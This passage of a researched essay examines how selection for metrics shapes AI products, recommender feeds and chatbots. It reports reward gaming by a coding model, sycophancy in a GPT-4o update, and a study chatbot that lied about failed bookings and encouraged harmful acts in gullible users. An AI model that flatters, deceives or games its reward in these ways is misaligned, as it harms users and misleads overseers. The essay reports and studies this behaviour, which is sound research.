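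Companies can run more tests with the same number of users by putting each user in several at once, though the tests can interfere with one another. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) works out how best to divide a limited number of users among a known set of tests. Better allocation helps, but testing a thousand AI-written variants on 16 million separate users each would still require 16 billion people.

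Companies therefore screen most ideas before users see them. In 2023 Google ran 719,326 search quality tests with paid raters, more than 40 times the number of live experiments it ran. Such screening is a simple form of planning. If a computer can score variants by itself, as in the mathematics problems that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve worked on, selection needs no users, and computing power limits its speed.

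### Waiting for results

Tests also have to last long enough for the outcome to happen. Jackson and colleagues note that most Composer users responded within an hour of a suggested edit, but they expect agents on longer tasks to hear from users only every few hours or less often. That feedback should be clearer, because users will be judging finished work. People may take days to decide on a purchase, and a company that waits to see whether customers stay for six months can complete only two cycles a year.

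Running a test for longer only partly makes up for having fewer users. People differ in lasting ways, and *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that the uncertainty this causes remains however many days the same people stay in the test.

Platforms get around the delay with proxy metrics that they can measure in days. This usually works, at least for the results that platforms care about. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. But the exceptions can matter. When Facebook limited notifications to the relevant ones, users at first spent less time on the site, so a two-week test would have counted against the change, but after a year they were spending more time there than the comparison group.

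Short cycles also expose faults in a metric sooner. Cursor originally left Composer's invalid commands out of the training data, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. The engineers caught both problems and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, but this protects the product only to the extent that the score reflects what users want.

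Noise also limits how short a cycle can be. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. That is roughly enough to detect a 0.05-point change, though the real sensitivity is lower because each programmer makes many similar requests. A product with a thousandth of the traffic could still retrain every two hours, but it would mostly be responding to noise.

### Few models, many copies

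Training a frontier model from scratch takes so much computation that each company can try only a few versions. Besides the 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, 新智元 counts at least 28 from ten Chinese developers over the same period. Choosing the best of 42 models supplies at most 4 bits by the best-of-*n* formula.

Many products also share a base model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sharing a base saves a lot of training, but it leaves selection less variation to act on, and the products probably have many of the same weaknesses.

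The layers around a base model, such as its instructions, its tools and its further training for a particular product, are much easier to vary. Selection can run through thousands of cycles on these layers while the base stays the same. The experiments with random changes to language models suggested that how much this can achieve depends on what the base already contains.

### Would machine evolution be slow or dumb?

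Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI risk as Remmelt, thinks researchers underestimate evolution among machines. *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025) lists several errors that lead to this underestimate, including the assumption that machines would evolve slowly because living things did. The argument is about a future population of AI systems that maintain and reproduce themselves, down to robots making robot parts.

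Remmelt argues that slow biological evolution doesn't imply slow machine evolution, because code passes between machines much faster than genes pass between organisms. The cycle times above support this for software. But faster copying shortens only part of the cycle, since a variant still has to run long enough to show whether it does well. Physical parts also take time to build and wear out, and if the machines are independent, there might be nobody to copy the best design to all of them. So neither biological evolution nor the two-hour cycle of a coding assistant is a good guide to the speed of machine evolution.

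Remmelt thinks people who call evolution dumb picture it as a brute-force search through mutations that pass only from parents to offspring. Machines can also acquire code from one another and produce new code by learning and computation. This is right, and it can save a lot of time, as it did in Lo and Zhao's model. But most of the intelligence in such a process comes from the systems that write the variants, so the speed of the whole process is not evidence that blind selection is powerful by itself. Selection still influences which code lasts, possibly against the designers' intentions.

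Remmelt also argues that evolutionary feedback covers more than any control program can, because a program responds only to what its sensors and calculations pick up, while selection responds to any effect on whether code survives and spreads, including effects that nobody measures. That follows from the definition of fitness, but selection responds only weakly to some effects. In a population of 42 models, luck would outweigh any advantage much below 2 per cent. Counting the millions of running copies of each model does not change this if the copies are identical. Copies that kept their own memories or rewrote their own instructions, and passed the results to other copies, would give selection far more inherited variation to act on.

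## How strongly do engagement metrics steer recommender systems and their users?

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles each person sees, usually by predicting which ones that person will react to. Platforms retrain these systems continually, as ByteDance does with Monolith, so the systems provide evidence of how automated selection affects a product and its users.

### From one click to the next feed

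A recommender system logs what people click, watch, share and skip. It trains a model on these records to predict what each person will do next, ranks the available items by the predictions, and shows the top of the list. It then logs how people react and trains on that too. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of reaction, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. On TikTok, watch time and follows influence the feed most, according to research cited in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), so viewers train the system just by watching.

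Selection acts in four places in this loop, and people plan more in some of them than in others.

| What varies | Why some variants do better | Where people plan |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | The ranking shows posts with high predicted engagement to more people, who may share them further | Authors write the posts, and engineers decide which reactions count |
| Creators | Those who attract an audience carry on, while others copy them or give up | Many creators study their figures and adjust |
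| Ranking models | The company keeps the version that does best in an A/B test | Engineers design the versions and managers choose the metric |
| Users' habits | People repeat what the feed rewards | Usually very little |

### How a loop can make its users more predictable

If a system is scored on how well it predicts clicks, its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. Suppose half the readers of a news app have varied tastes, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 50 per cent of the time. The other half read about a single political cause, and the system is right about them 90 per cent of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If its recommendations bore the varied readers until they make up only a fifth of the audience, accuracy rises to 82 per cent, although the system predicts each kind of reader no better than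 before.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will exploit this second route. An ordinary prediction model usually doesn't, because training reduces its error on the current examples regardless of how its output changes later ones. Krueger and colleagues added a layer of selection on top of this training. They used population-based training, in which many models learn in parallel and a program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals.

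In one of their tests, each learner played a game against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, so a learner that considers only the current reward should defect, and ordinary learners did. But always defecting averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. With population-based training and a large population, the learners often ended up cooperating.

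The training rule inside each learner was as short-sighted as before. Some learners happened to cooperate, earned more because of their own earlier cooperation, and left more copies. This happened even when the program copied learners after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too. Selection favoured behaviour that looks like investing in the future, even though it acted only on rewards the learners had already received. Learners using Q-learning, a common learning method, also kept cooperating in three runs out of five without any copying between them.

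Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender, assuming that seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and that users who dislike the top article visit less often. With selection among 20 models, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in models with more than 60 per cent accuracy, so less accurate models apparently could not exploit the effect.

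Moving learners between environments, so that each one's investments benefit its successor, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the simulated recommender. An ordinary A/B test, by contrast, usually keeps each person on one version of the product throughout, so a version that makes its users more active gets credit for the increase.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period with one that optimised only for the user's next choice. The simulated users' preferences changed in response to what they saw. The long-term recommender pushed nearly everyone's preferences towards the same point, and the other did so less strongly. When users got random recommendations, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

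To measure the unwanted part of the change, Carroll and colleagues add up, over time,

E[*x*·*u* − *x*·*u*_safe].

Here *x* describes the item a user chose, *u* is the user's preferences under the recommender, and *u*_safe is the preferences the user would have had under random recommendations. The result is large if people enjoy their feed only because it has changed them. On an evaluation that took this into account, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one. The short-sighted one did 40 per cent worse than a recommender with a penalty for such changes. Planning ahead made the shift larger, but the short-sighted recommender, which had no plan for its users' preferences, also changed them.

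The users in both studies were invented, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how often manipulative shifts occur in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a later field experiment on a video platform, in which a campaign changed at most one in 400 of the recommendations that users received. Their total use rose by about 2 per cent during the campaign week and their use at night by nearly 15 per cent, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The recommender had adapted to the intervention. This shows feedback between a system and its users' habits, though not that the users became easier to predict.

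### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-documented case of a metric changing what people post began in January 2018, when Facebook started ranking its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe the point system. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a share without text was worth five, and a significant comment or share was worth 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post with 500 likes earned 500 points, while one with ten likes and 20 long comments earned 610, whether or not the comments were angry.

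Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would strengthen ties between friends and family, and expected people to spend less time on the site. The documents show the company also wanted to stop a decline in comments and original posts. Time on the site fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage and sensationalism, which nobody had planned.

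*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) uses a simple model to show how giving more weight to shares and likes can move extreme articles up the page. An article's popularity is its number of clicks plus η times its number of shares, likes and similar responses. More popular articles appear higher on the page, where they attract more clicks. Suppose 100 people click on a moderate article and five share it, while 60 click on an extreme one and 20 share it. If η is 1, the moderate article leads 105 to 80, but if η is 5, the extreme one leads 160 to 125 and its higher position brings it more clicks in the next round.

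The result depends on people with extreme views sharing more readily than moderates. If everyone is equally willing to share, a higher η brings clicks closer to the truth and reduces polarisation. Germano and colleagues think this second case may describe entertainment and other non-political material. The same ranking rule can therefore be harmless for one kind of content and damaging for another.

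### How creators responded

In April 2019, 15 months after the change, Facebook's researchers recorded an estimate by a Polish party's social media team that the new ranking had raised negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent of its output. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

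This evidence is testimony from people who had their own interests at stake. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in six months, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negativity. Even so, Facebook received similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and its own data scientists took them seriously. Engagement metrics seem to steer creators substantially, although nobody has measured this as carefully as the effects on users.

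*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which people learn what spreads and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Much of this learning works through planning. The Polish team could look at its figures and change its next post without first losing its audience to a nastier rival, just as a manager can cut costs before the firm goes bankrupt.

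Facebook's staff noticed the problem within months, but correcting it took years. In spring 2020 the company stopped favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of shares, but only for civic and health information. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it materially reduced the interactions that the metric counted. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political content. The original side effect was unintended, but managers made a deliberate choice to keep the metric once they knew about it.

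### What ranking does to attention

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users then rated both sets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) describes a more recent study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), which also found that the ranking favours posts that provoke anger, and that replies make such posts more visible.

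Users may like angry tweets, and the comparison with followed accounts partly allows for this because users chose those accounts themselves. Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, users preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the newest ones by 0.18. At least for politics, the tweets that held users' attention differed from the ones they said they wanted.

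Ranking by what people say they want would remove only some of the hostility. Milli and colleagues made a third list from the tweets each user had rated most highly. It contained less hostility than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both.

Americans prefer chronological feeds to ranked ones by 46 to 26 per cent, but the heaviest users of social media prefer ranked feeds by 44 to 38, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. People who like ranked feeds may use them more, or heavy use may change what people like, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

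In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the chronological and ranked feeds of X users in 2023. News outlets supplied 27 per cent of the posts in chronological feeds but 11 per cent in ranked ones. The average post had about 13,200 likes in a ranked feed and 2,800 in a chronological one.

Ranking also affects how long people stay on a platform. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content. Cunningham and colleagues put the increase in such content at 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The normal ranking at the time used measures of quality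 as well as engagement, so the experiment compared chronological feeds with ranking that combined engagement-seeking and deliberate correction.

Platforms do not always rank posts in the way that keeps people on the site longest. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a six-month experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. Some participants kept their normal feeds, while a browser extension gave the others one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X.

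### Would people divide without a ranking algorithm?

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a simple platform where language models with different personalities could only post, repost and follow one another. No algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, but the users still formed echo chambers, a small elite received most of the attention, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. Larooij and Törnberg tried six remedies, including hiding engagement figures, and concluded that the problems may be built into the structure of social media.

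This is a good reason not to blame ranking algorithms for all online division. But it doesn't show that division appears without selection, because a repost is a copy, and posts that attract more reposts spread at the expense of the rest. The ranking algorithm speeds up the selection that people started by choosing what to repost.

It is also uncertain how well language models stand in for people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of promoting news, and compared the results for one method with a similar experiment on people. The effects were in the same direction and similar in size relative to the amount of news added. This is encouraging for predicting short-term engagement, but predicting how a whole network will develop is much harder.

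### What ranking does to beliefs

Three months of Guess and colleagues' chronological feeds had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Another experiment during the same election cut posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 people and did not change polarisation either. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the research, said social media's role in rising polarisation was "potentially overstated", according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. He added that it could still have contributed in the past.

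An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests why switching an algorithm off might reveal so little. They randomly assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people already using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on those views.

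The people who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't make people unfollow those accounts, so an experiment that only turns it off can miss an effect that happened years earlier.

But only 24 per cent of participants started on the chronological feed, and most of them had presumably chosen it, so they may react differently from others. The shift also occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

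The conservative tilt isn't necessarily the result of blind selection, because a platform's owner can influence its ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. Engagement may therefore explain some of the tilt, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

Targeting hostile posts directly does change how people feel about political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. Moving them down for ten days narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues'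 alternatives narrowed it by 1.5 degrees. For comparison, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States in recent decades.

These were deliberate attempts to change feelings, so they show that feeds can influence people but not how much engagement metrics have done so. The benefits were also small. Stray and colleagues' combined measure of polarisation changed by only 0.027 standard deviations, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

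All of these experiments leave out an important way that ranking could affect users, which is by changing what creators produce. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, politicians and publishers keep writing for everyone else. Stray and colleagues expect a change for all users to have a larger effect, partly because creators would adapt to it.

Facebook's 2018 change did apply to every user, and Germano and colleagues used surveys to look for its effects. In Italy, they compared people who formed political opinions through the internet with people who did not, before and after the change. The share who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by about 5 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a starting level of 36 per cent in the whole sample. The increase became clear only in the third month. Affective polarisation, meaning warmth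 towards one's own side and dislike of the other, rose by about 0.12 standard deviations according to their results table, although their text gives 0.9. In the United States, the share of Facebook users who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 points relative to users of other social media.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and something else may have affected internet users in 2018. There was an election that March, though excluding the pre-election months made the estimates larger. If the estimates are right, a ranking change for a whole population affects polarisation several times as much as the changes in Stray and colleagues' experiment did.

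Engagement metrics therefore steer attention strongly, and probably creators too. Their effect on beliefs is small over a few weeks or months, and its cumulative size over several years is still unclear.

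## What happens when chatbots are selected for user approval and return visits?

A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. Selection for approval or return visits therefore changes how a chatbot talks to people, including how readily it agrees with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters users or agrees with them despite the evidence.

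### How users' reactions reach the model

Users can influence a chatbot during training, in tests before a launch, and by leaving for a rival afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first two routes. In training, a program rates the model's answers and makes highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Before a launch, the company runs an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between versions and how much they use each one.

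Training can change behaviour much more than the A/B test can. Picking the best of five finished versions supplies at most 1.2 bits, while training can adjust billions of parameters in response to a great many rated answers.

According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), human feedback is still central to training, although developers now often add synthetic data. Most of this feedback reflects what people like at the time, which may differ from what is good for them in the long run.

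### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

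Giving user ratings more weight can make training favour a flattering answer over an honest one. In an invented example, the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

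The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

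Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) reports that engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and tested a handful on users. People preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but the company released it anyway.

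Selection seems to have produced the flattery. Nobody is known to have asked for it, and OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it. But people decided to reward thumbs-up ratings, to track return visits and to launch HH over their colleagues' objections. They could have tested for sycophancy, as Anthropic had been doing since 2022.

Even a careful A/B test can miss a rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose an update raised that share to 0.08 per cent. Among 800 million weekly users, that would mean 80,000 more people with these signs each week. By the formula for A/B tests, detecting the rise would take about 1.2 million users on each version, even if the company could measure the signs perfectly. Detecting a one-point rise in a 50 per cent approval rate takes only 40,000 users per version. Selection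 by small tests therefore favours changes that please many people slightly, even if those changes seriously harm a few.

### Selecting replies that bring people back

Some developers have selected for engagement openly. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made a chatbot more engaging without retraining it. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message. A smaller model trained on millions of past exchanges predicted how the user would react to each reply, and the app sent the one with the best predicted reaction.

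In a 30-day A/B test on new users, they compared three versions of the smaller model with a chatbot that did no such selection.

| Reaction the smaller model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

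Choosing the best of four replies supplies at most 0.9 bits of selection per message, yet it had a large effect. Of the three versions, the one with the longest conversations brought back the fewest users, so the choice of proxy metric also mattered. These are all measures of engagement, so they don't show whether returning users were better off.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on approval alone to see what it would learn (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a safety-trained model of eight billion parameters. In each round, it talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies as such users might, and training made the approved replies more likely.

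Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence if the user wanted to hear that.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. In a later experiment on the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users did, and the background information included hints about how independent or gullible each user was. The model learned to encourage gullible users' harmful behaviour while giving the others sound advice.

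Selection for user approval can favour a model that treats even a small minority of users differently. Suppose 2 per cent of users approve only of encouragement, and the rest approve only of honest advice. A model that gives everyone honest advice earns 98 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone earns 2 per cent. A model that can tell the groups apart can earn 100 per cent, and the users who get honest advice will notice nothing wrong.

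Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made the problem harder to find. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them.

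The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to single out vulnerable users, if they exist and the model can recognise them. It doesn't show how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers built the vulnerable users into their simulation. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually knows nothing about them.

### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

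Competition can have side effects even when the audience doesn't ask for flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write pairs of sales pitches based on real product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair, and training made the models more likely to produce the one the majority chose. One version of the training also taught the models to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign messages and social media posts.

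After this version of the training, the models beat their untrained originals in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault before and after training.

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
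| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. Its pitches contained a misrepresentation only 0.3 percentage points more often, so falsehood can't explain most of that advantage. People probably liked something else about the pitches, and the slight loss of accuracy was a side effect. Selection of this kind can make lies more common without favouring them, as long as the audience can't spot them.

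### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher, according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

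However, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared flattery with criticism, so the criticism may have caused some of the difference.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and found smaller effects. In the three-week study of 1,364 people, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as before, but became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

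In another of their experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they most wanted to keep using, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that gave everyone the most popular version would therefore choose the sycophantic one, although almost half of these users preferred another.

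### Where the flattery comes from

Chatbots can be sycophantic before they are selected for user approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned from example conversations, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

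*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Models that have only learned to predict text already give weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if it comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly keep their answer when a user simply objects to it. Models abandon their answers more readily after further training, even if that training used only example conversations.

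By contrast, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flaws in human feedback can make reward signals favour agreement over accuracy, and finds that the size of this bias predicts which way a model's behaviour will drift. The two views are compatible, because human writing and the developers' choice of examples supply the tendency to agree, and rewarding approval can then strengthen it, just as breeders start with variation that already exists.

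Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may matter more than users' preferences. That seems right for the models they tested, but unlike GPT-4o, those models were not trained on ratings from a mass-market product's own users. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how much the thumbs-up signal contributed in April 2025.

### Is a model that understands its users still blind?

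The training loop in these experiments compares scores without representing what will happen to a user, though the model it produces may represent this. Chai's system already meets a minimal definition of a planner, since it predicts how the user will react to each of four replies and chooses among them, but it predicts only a message or two ahead.

Williams and colleagues' chatbot recognised gullible users, but a fixed habit triggered by certain cues would have exploited them just as well as planning. To check for anything more than habit, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Training had not included any written reasoning, so selection had not rewarded these justifications directly. Still, as Williams and colleagues point out,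 a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Training over conversations of up to ten steps didn't make the model noticeably more harmful, perhaps because that training was unstable.

The evidence for planning in this small model is therefore weak, but nothing in the training loop rules it out. If planning how to win approval gets better ratings than habit does, training will favour it in any model capable of it. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem plan far better than an eight-billion-parameter chatbot from 2024. Blind selection for approval could produce models that plan how to win it, much as natural selection produced animals that plan.

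This would matter most when someone tries to correct the behaviour. In the booking task, the chatbot needed a new round of training to get around the filter, whereas a planner that understood the filter could change tactics within a conversation.

### What pushes back

OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version it restored was also sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

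In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and was better at recognising distress. That month, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cared less about how long people spent using ChatGPT than about whether they got what they came for, but that it also tracked whether they returned. A company can't tell from return visits whether people find its product useful or depend on it.

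Competition soon worked against the safer model. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Here too, managers could respond before many customers had left.

Users are divided over flattery. HH's flattery drew immediate complaints, yet many people also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9 per cent of them, while other users valued the validation as support. OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway in February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026).

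Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that its metrics don't measure, but they usually come after the harm. Character.AI, a companion service, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users before it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The order of these events does not show that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

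## Who wins when blind selection meets deliberate opposition?

Courts and regulators have dealt with engagement-driven chatbots for only a few years, but doctors and farmers have opposed evolving populations for much longer. Their record shows how far blind selection can change the world while people are deliberately trying to stop it.

### Resistance in twelve days

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Baym, Lieberman and colleagues filled a 120 by 60 centimetre dish with bands of agar and put *E. coli* in the drug-free bands at the ends. Towards the middle, the dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim rose tenfold per band, up to 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli*. The bacteria spread until the drug stopped them. Then a resistant mutant appeared at the border, its descendants filled the next band, and the process repeated. The bacteria reached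 the highest dose in ten days and were by then 10,000 times as resistant as at the start. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they took twelve days and became 100,000 times as resistant.

The bacteria could not cross directly from a drug-free band to the highest dose of either drug. When the researchers put a band with a moderate dose in between, mutants with partial resistance multiplied there until one acquired the further mutations it needed.

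The most resistant bacteria were often behind the front, and some were trapped there because their relatives had already eaten the food around them. When Baym and colleagues moved a few of these ahead of the front, they grew where the bacteria at the front could not. A planner in charge of the bacteria would have moved them at once, but selection could spread only the mutants that happened to arise in the right place.

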